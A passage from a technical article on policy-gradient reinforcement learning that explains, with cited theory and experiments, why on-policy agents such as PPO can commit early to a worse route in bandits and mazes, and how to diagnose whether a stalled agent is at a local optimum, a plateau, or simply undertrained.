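Their main theorem states that an on-policy algorithm can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm. The reason is a fact about infinite products. Suppose the chance of trying another arm is $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The chance of never having tried one after $T$ steps is then

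$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

which goes to zero, so the agent eventually tries something else. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the product levels off at one half. Half the runs never try another arm, however long training lasts.

Natural policy gradient without a baseline fails this condition when rewards are positive, because its committal rate is infinite. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. The rates differ because the plain update to the pulled arm's score includes a factor of $1 - \pi(a)$, which makes the steps smaller as the agent commits to an arm, while the natural update removes that factor.

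With two arms, a reward of 1, a step size of 0.5 and no baseline, plain policy gradient needs about 100 more pulls of the same arm to reduce the other arm's probability from 1% to 0.5%, and about 1,000 to reduce it from 0.1% to 0.05%. With natural policy gradient, each pull reduces the other arm's probability by about 39%.

A low committal rate doesn't guarantee success. An algorithm that never changes its policy has a low rate but learns nothing. The rate is also low when the baseline is too high, but then the algorithm moves away from every arm it pulls and never settles.

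Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can't both be certain of finding the best arm and converge faster than $1/t$, unless it has some way to commit faster to that arm than to all the others. The natural method is much the faster of the two with exact gradients, but its speed becomes a risk when the agent has to learn from samples. They suggest running a fast algorithm several times and keeping the best result. In the example above, where a run has a 64% chance of never trying the better arm, the chance that seven independent runs all fail to try it is only about 4%.

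These results assume noiseless rewards, so the risk comes entirely from which arms the agent happens to pull. The results also hold when each update averages over any fixed number of pulls, so batching doesn't remove the risk.

### Why subtracting the average helps

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) showed that natural policy gradient is guaranteed to find the best arm, with its update rule unchanged, if it subtracts the average reward under the current policy. This holds with noisy rewards if the step size also shrinks in a prescribed way. The expected shortfall then falls in proportion to $1/t$.

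When the agent pulls the 0.7 arm nearly all the time, the average reward is close to 0.7, so another pull of that arm scores almost zero relative to the average and barely changes the policy. This lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1, so the agent keeps trying the other arms now and then. When it pulls the best one, the reward of 1 scores about +0.3. As the agent pulls the best arm more often, the average rises past 0.7 and the 0.7 arm begins to lose probability.

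Lower variance can't explain this result. As the policy becomes deterministic, the variance of the natural gradient grows without limit both with and without the baseline, but the agent can get trapped only without the baseline.

Even if the agent is certain to escape eventually, that may not help much in practice. Mei, Chung and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards. The best arm had an average reward of about 0.97, and the second-best had 0.95. The agent started out pulling the second-best arm 88% of the time and took about 8 million updates to leave it.

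### Stuck for a very long time

Plain softmax policy gradient has the same gap between its eventual result and its result after a realistic amount of training. In *Small steps no more*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) proved that in a bandit whose arms all have different average rewards, the method converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate (also called the step size). Earlier proofs had required tiny rates, about 0.00007 in their four-armed test problem. They tried rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten runs of a million steps at each rate. All the runs at 1 and 10 converged quickly, but one run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best arm at the end.

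Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, measured how often this happens in a problem with two arms. The better arm pays +1 with probability 55% and −1 otherwise, and the other arm pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the gap between the averages is 0.1. They ran the plain method 10,000 times at each learning rate and counted the runs that had done worse than choosing arms at random:

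| Learning rate | Failed after 5,000 steps | Failed after 20,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 15.5% |

At the lowest rate, more than nine in ten of the failures had recovered by the later check, compared with fewer than a quarter at the highest rate. According to the theory, the critical rate is close to the gap between the arms, so choosing a safe constant rate requires some idea of the size of that gap, which is part of what the agent is trying to learn. With more arms, the rate has to be even lower.

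With many arms, the loop can also amplify a small random lead. Suppose two arms give rewards of 1.00 and 0.98, the others give much less, and the average reward is 0.3. By chance, the agent pulls the best arm 10% of the time and the second-best 15% of the time. The gradient for the best arm's score is 0.10 × 0.70, or 0.070, and for the second-best it is 0.15 × 0.68, or 0.102. So the second-best arm's lead grows even without more bad luck. Once the agent has almost stopped pulling the poor arms, the average reward lies between 0.98 and 1.00, and the gradient raises the best arm's score and lowers the second-best's, but by then the agent may hardly ever pull the best arm.

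*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyses this situation using a continuous-time approximation. The method effectively settles on one of the two good arms at random unless the learning rate is on the order of the square of the gap between them, or smaller. For a gap of 0.02, that is around 0.0004. With a larger rate, there is a constant probability that the agent stays mostly on the wrong arm for as long as training lasts. The proof needs a moderately large number of arms, and Lattimore's simulations suggest that the effect disappears with only three.

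The method works when the learning rate is small enough, and Lattimore (2026) extended this result to ordinary step-by-step updates in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee for any constant learning rate to policies that compute their scores from features of the arms, under some conditions on those features.

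### From bandits to mazes

The most maze-like experiment in this literature, by Chung and colleagues, uses a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room. The two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room contains a goal worth 1, which is still the best choice after discounting. Chung and colleagues again used natural policy gradient, shifted the baseline up or down from its least noisy value in each state, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

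Lower baselines made the policy less random sooner and tended to leave the agent with a lower return. With the baseline shifted by −1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal before time ran out. Higher baselines led to better returns, although the policies remained too random to collect the full reward. Chung and colleagues calculated the value of every action exactly, so errors in a critic can't explain the difference. The experiment supports their view that committal behaviour also occurs in problems with many steps, but they say their proofs don't extend easily to such problems.

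PPO differs from both the natural policy gradient and the plain softmax method in these theorems. Mei and colleagues (2021) note that people often interpret PPO and its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization, as versions of natural policy gradient. They conclude that such algorithms make it unavoidable to try several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. This seems too strong for PPO, because PPO subtracts an estimate of the average return, and the 2023 result shows that subtracting the true average is enough to make natural policy gradient safe in a bandit. PPO also clips its objective and reuses each batch, and the 2021 paper leaves the effect of such proximal updates open.

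If PPO's critic starts by predicting zero everywhere, the baseline is too low when returns are positive, so the agent's first results all look good. When returns are negative, as with a penalty for distance, the baseline is too high and the first results look bad. Either effect should fade as the critic learns. But for states in front of the wall, an accurate critic predicts the return from stopping at the wall. Going there again then has an advantage of about zero, so the policy update does not discourage it.

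A more basic difference is that a bandit arm always has the same average reward, while the average return from starting a detour depends on how well the agent handles the rest of it. In the earlier example, starting the detour is worse than walking to the wall until the agent gets about 95% of its choices right. Before that point, even a learner certain to find the best arm would correctly choose the wall, but that choice denies the agent the practice that would make the detour worthwhile. The detour is also much easier to lose than a single arm because it takes several right choices in a row.

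Mei, Chung and colleagues extend their 2023 guarantee to problems with many states. They assume the agent knows the true values and that every episode has some chance of starting in any state, including states beyond the wall. An agent that always starts in front of the wall doesn't meet the second condition.

Comparing runs with different seeds can help distinguish bad luck from an average update that points the wrong way. If bad luck is the cause, some runs should fail and others succeed, as in the two-armed bandit, where 5%, 14% and 22% of runs failed. In Trott and colleagues' point maze, all five PPO runs with the distance reward failed, which suggests that the average update favoured the dead end.

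*Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) reports a similar pattern outside mazes. Its PPO-based agent chooses how hard a simulated bricklayer works over a 49-year career. Hard work pays more right away but wears out the body, and past a certain point the wear speeds up. In eight of ten runs, the agent settled within the first 1% of training on maximum effort at the start of the career. These runs all ended with a score of about 0.52 for the bricklayer's physical condition, compared with 0.79 for the best plan the researchers could compute.

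Maass and Janzen attribute this to the average update, which points towards working too hard. At the start of the career there is no damage yet, so working harder brings an immediate gain and no immediate loss. Their proof covers only a simplified problem with two actions, and two of the ten runs did escape. But if they are right, larger batches won't solve the problem, because they would only estimate the same update more precisely.

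## What does PPO add to the problem?

A misleading reward and the feedback loop of on-policy sampling can trap any policy-gradient agent, including one trained with REINFORCE. PPO adds a clipped objective and many updates from each batch. Most PPO implementations also share conventions that aren't part of the algorithm, such as how they sample continuous actions and rescale advantages.

### Unlikely actions rise slowly

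With the usual clipping range of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in an action's probability once it has grown by a fifth. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training language models, calculates the resulting ceiling for two actions. An action with a probability of 0.01 has a ceiling of 0.012. An action at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, and because no probability can exceed 1, a good result can still push it to 0.999. Clipping does not limit increases for any action that starts above about 0.83.

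Suppose an agent heads for the opening in 1% of episodes, and the only attempt in a batch of 100 episodes succeeds. With a clip range of 0.2, PPO's ceiling for that rate after the update is 1.2%. Even at 1.2%, the next batch has a 30% chance of containing no attempt, compared with 37% before the update. If every batch contained a success, raising the rate from 1% to 50% would still take at least 22 batches.

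The clip limits the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which can be a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a rise from 0.01% to 1% with a fall from 99% to 80%. The rise is far outside the clipping range because the probability grows a hundredfold, even though it changes by only about one percentage point. The fall is 19 points, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the range.

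The ceiling is also the same for a good result and a much better one. A larger advantage produces a larger gradient, but if the updates raise both actions to the ceiling, each becomes 20% more likely and the ratio between their probabilities stays the same.

### A bandit that drifts away from its best arm

*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simplified PPO in which every update goes all the way to the clipping limit. After the agent pulls one arm of a bandit, the algorithm multiplies that arm's probability by 1.2 if the reward is positive and by 0.8 if it is negative. The other arms share the difference equally. In the paper's example, three arms give rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, and their starting probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

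| Arm pulled | Chance | Best arm's probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best (reward 1) | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Middle (reward 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Worst (reward −50) | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.176, so the best arm's probability is expected to fall. Wang and colleagues calculate that the arm's expected probability is about 0.001 by the sixth update.

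One pull of the middle arm cuts the best arm's probability by 30%, even though the clipping range is 20%. This can happen because the clip constrains only sampled actions, as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. If a batch contains no attempt at the detour, the clip doesn't stop the detour's probability from falling.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best arm's expected probability falls at every update of the simplified algorithm if, at the start,

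$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\pi_0(a^*)^2 \;<\; \sum_{a \in \text{other good arms}} \pi_0(a)^2 \;-\; \sum_{a \in \text{bad arms}} \pi_0(a)^2$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms, $a^*$ is the best one, and an arm is good if its reward is positive and bad if it is negative. In the example, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.32. An agent that starts by pulling all arms equally often never meets the condition.

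The analysis uses the raw reward where PPO uses an advantage, so 0.5 always counts as a good result. Subtracting the average reward would help less than usual here, because the −50 reward lowers the initial average to −9.5. The average rises above 0.5 only when the agent pulls the best arm more than 101 times as often as the worst.

Wang and colleagues also ran real PPO on this bandit from random starting policies. It got trapped in 30% of the runs, while plain policy gradient could find the best arm, and they infer that the fixed clipping range is the main cause. But that is only three failures in ten runs. Even if plain policy gradient never failed, two equally reliable methods would produce a three-to-none split about one time in five. In a second bandit, with continuous actions, PPO got trapped in 20% of the runs.

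Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) provide stronger evidence in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their bandit has 100 actions. Half give no reward, nearly all the rest give about 0.5, and one gives 1. Clipped PPO got stuck on the 0.5 actions in about half of 20 runs. They also tested a version of PPO that replaces the clip with a penalty on the new policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old one, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. That version found the best action in every run. In its idealised form, it multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the advantage, so better actions gain probability relative to worse ones.

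Hsu and colleagues chose a high learning rate to make the failure show up quickly. Cutting it a hundredfold reduced clipped PPO's failures to 15% of runs. The problem also grows with the number of actions, and a maze agent often chooses among only a few moves, so these figures may overstate the risk at any single step.

### A wider range for unlikely actions

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to adapt the clipping range to each action. The algorithm calculates how far an action's probability could rise or fall while keeping the policy within a fixed KL divergence of the old one, and uses those values as the limits. Ordinary clipping permits a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which corresponds to a divergence of about 0.02. With the same divergence allowed, an action with a probability of 0.01 could rise to about 0.045 instead of 0.012.

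They tested this on six simulated robot tasks with ten runs each. The adaptive version earned a higher average reward than ordinary PPO on five of them, including 3,887 against 3,276 on a two-legged walker. It did worse on the sixth, an arm that reaches for a target. On four tasks it needed about three-fifths as many steps as ordinary PPO to reach a set score. Its policies also stayed more random. Widening the range to 0.6 for every action failed on most of the tasks.

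### Does the clip itself make a policy less random?

The most direct measurements come from language models, where each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). The training algorithm is usually GRPO, which clips as PPO does but compares several answers to the same question instead of using a critic.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with random rewards. These rewards teach the model nothing, so any steady change in its entropy must come from the algorithm. PPO's upper clipping limit, which applies to good actions, lowered entropy, while the lower limit, which applies to bad ones, raised it. With both set at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, so the model became less random.

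This depends on the policy already strongly favouring one action in most states. When Park and colleagues started from a nearly uniform policy, entropy stayed roughly constant. If the same holds for a navigator, clipping would have little effect at the start of training and would later strengthen whatever preference the agent had acquired.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in another model trained with random rewards. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. The clip was active for at most 0.2% of tokens.

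Park and colleagues removed the ceiling altogether when training a model with real rewards for solving mathematics problems. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, but its accuracy on a single attempt stayed at about 38%.

Smaller changes have had mixed results. *DAPO* raised the ceiling from 0.2 to 0.28, which kept entropy up, and the score on a mathematics competition rose from 36% to 38%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of similar training runs, reports that a higher ceiling delayed the loss of entropy but didn't prevent it. *POPE* (2026) reports that on problems the model almost never solves, a higher ceiling makes the model less sure of its usual tokens, but a few updates can't teach it a complete correct solution, so it becomes more random without learning to succeed. A navigation agent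 that has completed a long detour only once could well have the same trouble.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of giving each action its own limits. On mathematics benchmarks, the method did better than both the fixed range and the higher ceiling, and the policies it trained kept more of their entropy.

### Where a continuous policy starts

A navigation agent that sets its speed and turning rate has continuous actions, which the policy usually samples from a Gaussian distribution. The network sets the mean, and the standard deviation, $\sigma$, determines how widely the agent explores. Any problems the Gaussian causes aren't specific to PPO, because other policy-gradient methods use it too.

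Hsu and colleagues built a one-step task whose reward has two peaks, one of height 0.9 at +1 and one of height 1.1 at −2. The policy started as a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and clipped PPO settled on the lower, nearer peak. The starting distribution caused this. At the start, the nearer peak contributes about 0.39 to the average reward and the farther one about 0.15, and even an exact gradient, with no sampling noise, moves the centre towards the nearer peak.

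They then replaced the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which covers a fixed interval and can start out almost flat. Over the interval from −5 to 5, a flat distribution gives the peaks nearly equal weight, with contributions of 0.17 for the lower and 0.18 for the higher. The policy found the higher peak, and PPO with Beta policies also earned about twice the reward on a simulated humanoid.

Wang and colleagues also tried Beta policies in their continuous bandit and found that they behaved much like Gaussians. This may not conflict with Hsu and colleagues' results, because they credit their success on the two peaks to a flat starting distribution, and a Beta distribution doesn't have to start flat. Hsu and colleagues also expect both kinds of policy to fail when a wide range of actions earns a fairly high reward and only a very narrow range earns the highest. The maze is similar, because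 walking to the wall is easy and the detour takes several right choices, so even a policy that starts flat at each step isn't equally likely to try every route.

### Many updates from one batch

If every detour in a batch happened to fail, each of PPO's passes over the data would further lower the probability of starting a detour, until it reached the lower clipping limit. Reusing data could therefore make a policy settle on fewer routes sooner, but the experiments on reuse have measured a different kind of failure.

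In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, varying the number of passes over each batch. More passes made the policy network's internal features deteriorate faster. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. By then, most neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive, and the network chose almost uniformly among its actions in every state. An agent stuck at the wall instead keeps choosing the same action with high probability, so measuring entropy would distinguish the two failures.

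The clip didn't prevent this collapse. When an action's probability ratio reaches the clip limit in one state, the gradient from that sample disappears, but updates for other states still change the same network and can push the ratio past the limit. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) also notes that clipping does not strictly bound the ratio. Moalla and colleagues show that this problem gets worse as the network's features deteriorate, because the network then responds to different states in nearly the same way.

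The collapsed agents couldn't recover because their networks had become poor at learning anything new, a condition known as *loss of plasticity*. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, connect this loss with the narrowing of the policy. They prove that, under some conditions, as a Gaussian policy's $\sigma$ shrinks, PPO's gradients grow roughly like $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of its objective like $1/\sigma^2$, which makes updates harder to control. In their experiments, $\sigma$ also significantly affected how much plasticity the agent lost. A navigator that has narrowed its choices might then try the detour less often and learn less from each attempt. Narrowing can't be the only cause, though, since Moalla and colleagues' agents ended up with high entropy.

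Because PPO discards each batch, as other on-policy methods do, a rare completed detour influences only one training cycle directly.

Most PPO implementations also normalise advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose each episode counts as a single result, and 99 episodes end at the wall with a return of −1 while one detour succeeds with +1. After normalisation, the success scores about +10. If the detour fails with −8 instead, it scores about −10, although its return was much further from the average. Normalisation therefore gives a rare success as much weight as a much larger failure, which helps the agent learn the detour. It can do harm when every episode ends at the wall, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences into full-sized updates. Hsu and colleagues found that normalisation improved PPO's scores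 on some robot tasks and lowered them on others, but they did not measure its effect on narrowing.

An entropy weight of zero may speed up narrowing too, because nothing else in the objective directly rewards randomness.

### What the clip prevents

Limited updates also protect an agent from committing to one route too early. Suppose it heads for the wall in half of its episodes, and each batch pushes that share higher. The clip removes the incentive to raise it beyond 60% after the first batch, 72% after the second and 86% after the third. With 100 episodes per batch, the agent makes about 130 attempts at the detour in the first four batches. At the untrained success rate of one in 32, about four of them reach the goal. A single unrestricted update could have ended the attempts after the first 50.

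The floor matters more than the ceiling at this stage because nearly all early detours fail, and the floor slows the drop in their probability. When Park and colleagues removed the floor, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 53.5% to 50.2%, but scores varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference.

Removing the clip entirely is risky. When Chen and colleagues trained one model without it, accuracy climbed by 11 points in the first 100 steps, reaching 76.6%. About 50 steps later, the gradients exploded and performance dropped sharply.

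These experiments used bandits, games, simulated robots and mathematics problems, so they don't settle how much clipping contributed to the failures in Trott and colleagues' mazes, where the distance reward alone favours the dead end. Wijmans and colleagues also used PPO to train near-perfect indoor navigators, so the algorithm doesn't prevent agents from learning long routes around walls.

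## Is the stuck policy really at a local optimum?

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient finds the best policy in problems with finitely many states and actions. A maze divided into squares is such a problem, yet agents stall in mazes. An agent at the wall doesn't meet all the conditions of the proofs.

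The two-route example is small enough to check. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent sets out for the opening, and $q$ its accuracy at each of the five choices on the way. Its average return is

$$J(p,q) = -(1-p) + p\,(9q^5 - 8) = -1 + p\,(9q^5 - 7)$$

and the gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 9q^5 - 7 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 45\,p\,q^4$$

The first part is negative until $q$ reaches about 0.95, so until then training lowers $p$. The second part is never negative, because better accuracy can't hurt, but it is proportional to $p$. At 50% accuracy, the second part is 1.4 when the agent sets out half the time, 0.03 when it sets out 1% of the time, and zero when it never sets out.

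Suppose $p$ has reached zero while $q$ is 0.6. Any small change to the policy leaves $q$ well below 0.95, so setting out still earns less than −1 on average and the return does not improve. By the definition used so far, this policy is a local optimum, and so is every other policy with $p = 0$ and $q$ below about 0.95.

When $p$ is zero, the return is −1 whatever the value of $q$, so the stuck policy is on a flat ridge rather than at a peak. If the agent moved along the ridge to $q = 1$ and then raised $p$, its return would rise from −1 to +1 without ever dropping. But the gradient along the ridge is zero, so training doesn't move the agent in that direction.

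### Is there a valley to cross?

Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) proved in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that such paths exist for policies stored as a table and for a class of large neural networks. For any level of return, the policies that reach at least that level form a connected set, so a continuous path joins any two of them without dipping below the level. The proof assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state under every policy. This is false for an agent that never leaves the wall, but the ridge still provides a path in the example.

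The path is usually not a straight line. Halfway between the best policy ($p = q = 1$) and one that always walks to the wall and would get every choice wrong ($p = q = 0$), the average return is −4.36, lower than at either end. The return is therefore not a concave function of the policy, which Agarwal and colleagues also prove with a different small example. If it were concave, any local optimum would also be the best policy.

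DeWeese and Qu's left–right example, which goes back to Bhandari and Russo, did have a hump in its cost function, but a maze is different if the agent can tell places apart. Müller and Montúfar (2021) show in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If only the behaviour for one observation changes, the degree is at most the number of states that could produce that observation. In the left–right example, one setting controls two places, so the degree can be two and a hump can appear. For an agent that knows exactly where it is, the degree is one for each place, so changing its behaviour in one place makes the return either only rise or only fall. The agent can still face a slope that leads the wrong way until its behaviour in other places improves.

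### What the proofs require

Bhandari and Russo's argument relies on *policy improvement*, which means finding the best action in each state, assuming the agent follows its old policy afterwards, and then switching to those actions. Their first condition is that the agent can also represent the improved policy.

The left–right example fails here. With a discount factor of 0.8, always going left has a total discounted cost of 5 from the left place and 6 from the right one. Starting on the right, staying there for one step before going back to always going left lowers the cost to 4.8. Starting on the left, crossing to the right for one step first raises it to 6.8. The improved policy is therefore to stay put in both places, which a policy with a single setting for both can't do. An agent that can tell the places apart would make this change, and its next improvement would be to go right from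 both places.

The detour has the same structure. One improvement step corrects all five choices along it, because the right choice at each is better than the wrong one, and the next improvement step makes the agent start the detour. An agent that could evaluate every state would therefore need only two improvement steps to get from the policy stuck at the wall to the best policy.

The agent can't evaluate states it never reaches, which is where the other important condition comes in. The start-state distribution has to cover the states that the best policy visits. Agarwal and colleagues make this precise with the inequality

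$$V^* - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)} \times G$$

The left side is how far the current policy's return falls short of the best. $d^*(s)$ and $d^{\pi}(s)$ are the shares of time, with later steps discounted, that the best policy and the current one spend in state $s$. $G$ is the largest gain from moving to any other policy, as estimated from the gradient. If $G$ is zero and the ratio is finite, the shortfall must be zero, so the policy is optimal. For the policy stuck at the wall, $d^{\pi}$ is zero in every state beyond the opening, so the ratio is infinite and we can't tell from a zero gradient how good the policy is.

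Choosing where episodes start can keep the *distribution mismatch coefficient* finite. Agarwal and colleagues define it as the largest ratio, across all states, of the fraction of time the best policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there. If the best policy spends 20% of its time in a corridor and one training episode in a thousand starts there, the coefficient is at least 200.

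In the example, suppose a fraction $\mu$ of episodes start just beyond the opening. The second part of the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 45\,q^4\,\big[(1-\mu)\,p + \mu\big]$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and 50% accuracy, it is 0.28 even when $p$ is zero. The ridge now slopes towards better accuracy, and once $q$ passes 0.95, the gradient favours setting out. The local optimum disappears, even though the maze and rewards are unchanged.

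### Gradients that fade with distance

The signal also shrinks as the route gets longer. With 20 choices instead of five, the second part of the gradient is $180\,p\,q^{19}$, which at 50% accuracy is about 8,000 times smaller than with five.

Agarwal and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. Only one of the agent's four actions leads forward, and the agent chooses it less than a quarter of the time in every state. On a chain of 600 steps, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-71}$, even though the return is at least 75 below the best possible. On longer chains the higher-order derivatives vanish too, so methods that use curvature to leave flat spots don't help. Algorithms designed to explore systematically can solve such chains in a reasonable time.

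On this chain, as at the wall, the gradient is close to zero because the agent so rarely completes the route.

### How long is "eventually"?

A softmax policy never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so it can't be exactly on the ridge. Agarwal and colleagues prove that plain softmax policy gradient, with exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, converges to the best policy if training can start in any state. They leave open what happens when training can't start in some states.

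In the two-route example, an agent that always starts in front of the wall does escape eventually. If training begins at $p = q = 0.5$ and takes very small steps along the exact gradient, $p$ falls while $q$ slowly improves, and $p$ turns around when $q$ reaches 0.95. How low $p$ gets by then depends on the method:

| Method, with exact gradients | Lowest chance of setting out |
| --- | --- |
| Adjusting the probabilities directly | 0, permanently |
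| Softmax, five choices learned separately | about 1 in 9 trillion |
| Softmax, one skill shared by all five choices | 0.6% |
| Natural policy gradient, five choices learned separately | about 10% |

An agent that sets out once in nine trillion episodes will never do so in practice, so it makes no difference that its policy isn't strictly a local optimum. The third row is much better because each attempt trains all five choices at once. A neural network might do something similar if the choices look alike, for example if each one involves following a wall and turning at its end.

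Natural policy gradient does best because its updates don't depend on how often the agent visits a state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it gets within $\epsilon$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates, whatever the mismatch coefficient. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 20,000 updates to get within 1 of the best return. But the result assumes exact advantages for every state, including those beyond the opening. PPO has to estimate advantages from its own episodes, and if no episode goes through the opening, it has no data for the states beyond it.

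Good coverage doesn't make plain softmax policy gradient fast, either. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem with at most three actions per state. Training starts equally often in every state, the first policy chooses evenly among the actions, and the gradients are exact. The method still needs a number of updates that grows at least exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps of future reward matter. The problem contains a chain of key states. The number of updates needed to learn each one is at least roughly the number needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If an early state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

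Li and colleagues designed the problem to be hard, so it doesn't predict how long training takes in an ordinary maze. But an experiment in *Curious Explorer* (2021) supports the same conclusion. It used chains of crossroads with traps and compared training from a single start with training from a wider set of starting states. On chains of depth 20, the wider starts greatly improved the performance of Trust Region Policy Optimization, PPO's predecessor. REINFORCE earned no reward with or without them.

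### Four causes of a flat learning curve

When an agent's return stops rising, a local optimum is only one possible cause. The agent may be on a *plateau*, where progress is very slow but would speed up later. Its policy may be unable to represent the better route, or may lack the information to follow it. The training run may also be too short.

A useful check before looking for any of these is to score a hand-written version of the long route with the training reward, including the discount. If the long route earns less than standing at the wall, the agent has found the better of the two behaviors and the reward needs fixing.

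**Forcing the detour.** The most direct test for a local optimum is to make the stuck policy set out for the opening, then let it choose its own actions from there. In the example, the average return of these episodes estimates $9q^5 - 8$. If it is below −1, the gradient favours the wall; if it is above −1, the gradient already favours the detour, and the agent needs more attempts or more time. At 90% accuracy the true average is −2.69, and 400 forced episodes would usually estimate it to within about 0.4, so the test needs little compute. Repeating it later in training also shows whether $q$ is still improving.

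**Changing the source of the data.** *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa et al., 2019) studied plateaus in a bandit with two situations, each with a different right action. The network shares one parameter between the situations, so learning one tends to undo progress on the other. The agent first masters whichever situation it happens to be better at. By then it rarely chooses the right action in the other situation, so it gets little data about that action. If the agent is right 99% of the time in one situation and 1% in the other, its overall progress is more than 600 times slower than when it is right 50% of the time in both.

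A navigator trained on several goals could have this problem if some are in plain view and others are behind a wall. Schaul and colleagues eliminated the plateaus by training on actions chosen uniformly at random, or by showing the network the right answers. Either change stops the agent's performance from affecting the data it gets. If a stalled navigator learns the detour from another agent's data, its own data was limiting its learning. This could happen at either a plateau or a local optimum, so the forced detours are still needed to tell them apart.

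Training the same network, with the same observations, to imitate successful episodes tests whether the policy can represent the route. Failure suggests a problem with the network or with what the agent observes. For example, an agent that has no memory and sees only the wall in front of it may get the same view on the way to the opening as on the way back, so no fixed response is right both times. Müller and Montúfar note that problems of this kind can have strict local optima that are worse than the best policy, even when the policy is a simple table. Giving the agent its coordinates or a memory would show whether missing information is the cause.

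If the imitation works, ordinary training can continue from the resulting policy. If the agent then stays on the detour, its earlier trouble was with finding or practising the route, not with keeping it. If it drifts back to the wall, the reward may favour the wall, or the updates may be too unstable to preserve a long sequence of right choices.

| Cause | Forced detours | Copying a good route | Continuing from the copy |
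| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local optimum | Earn less than the wall | Works | Agent keeps the detour |
| Plateau | Earn more than the wall, or improve very slowly | Works | Agent keeps the detour |
| Missing information or capacity | Earn less than the wall | Fails | Not possible |
| Too little training | Improve steadily | Works | Agent keeps the detour |

### How much training is enough?

Training for longer would test whether the policy has had too little training, but a billion steps is a lot for a test. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property that predicts how much training a task needs. They compiled 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, the Procgen games and MiniGrid grid worlds, and listed every state in each. PPO found the best policy in 95 of the tasks within five million steps.

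Always picking the action with the highest average return, assuming random actions afterward, is optimal in 104 of the tasks. PPO solved 80 of these (77%) but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

The two-route example belongs with the second group. An agent that sets out and then acts at random averages −7.72, so under this rule it goes for the wall. Even after four right choices, choosing the fifth at random averages −3.5, which is worse than the wall's −1. A planner would have to try every sequence of six decisions before the detour looked better. With a sparse reward, setting out looks better straight away, but the planner needs about 22 random attempts for an even chance of seeing a success.

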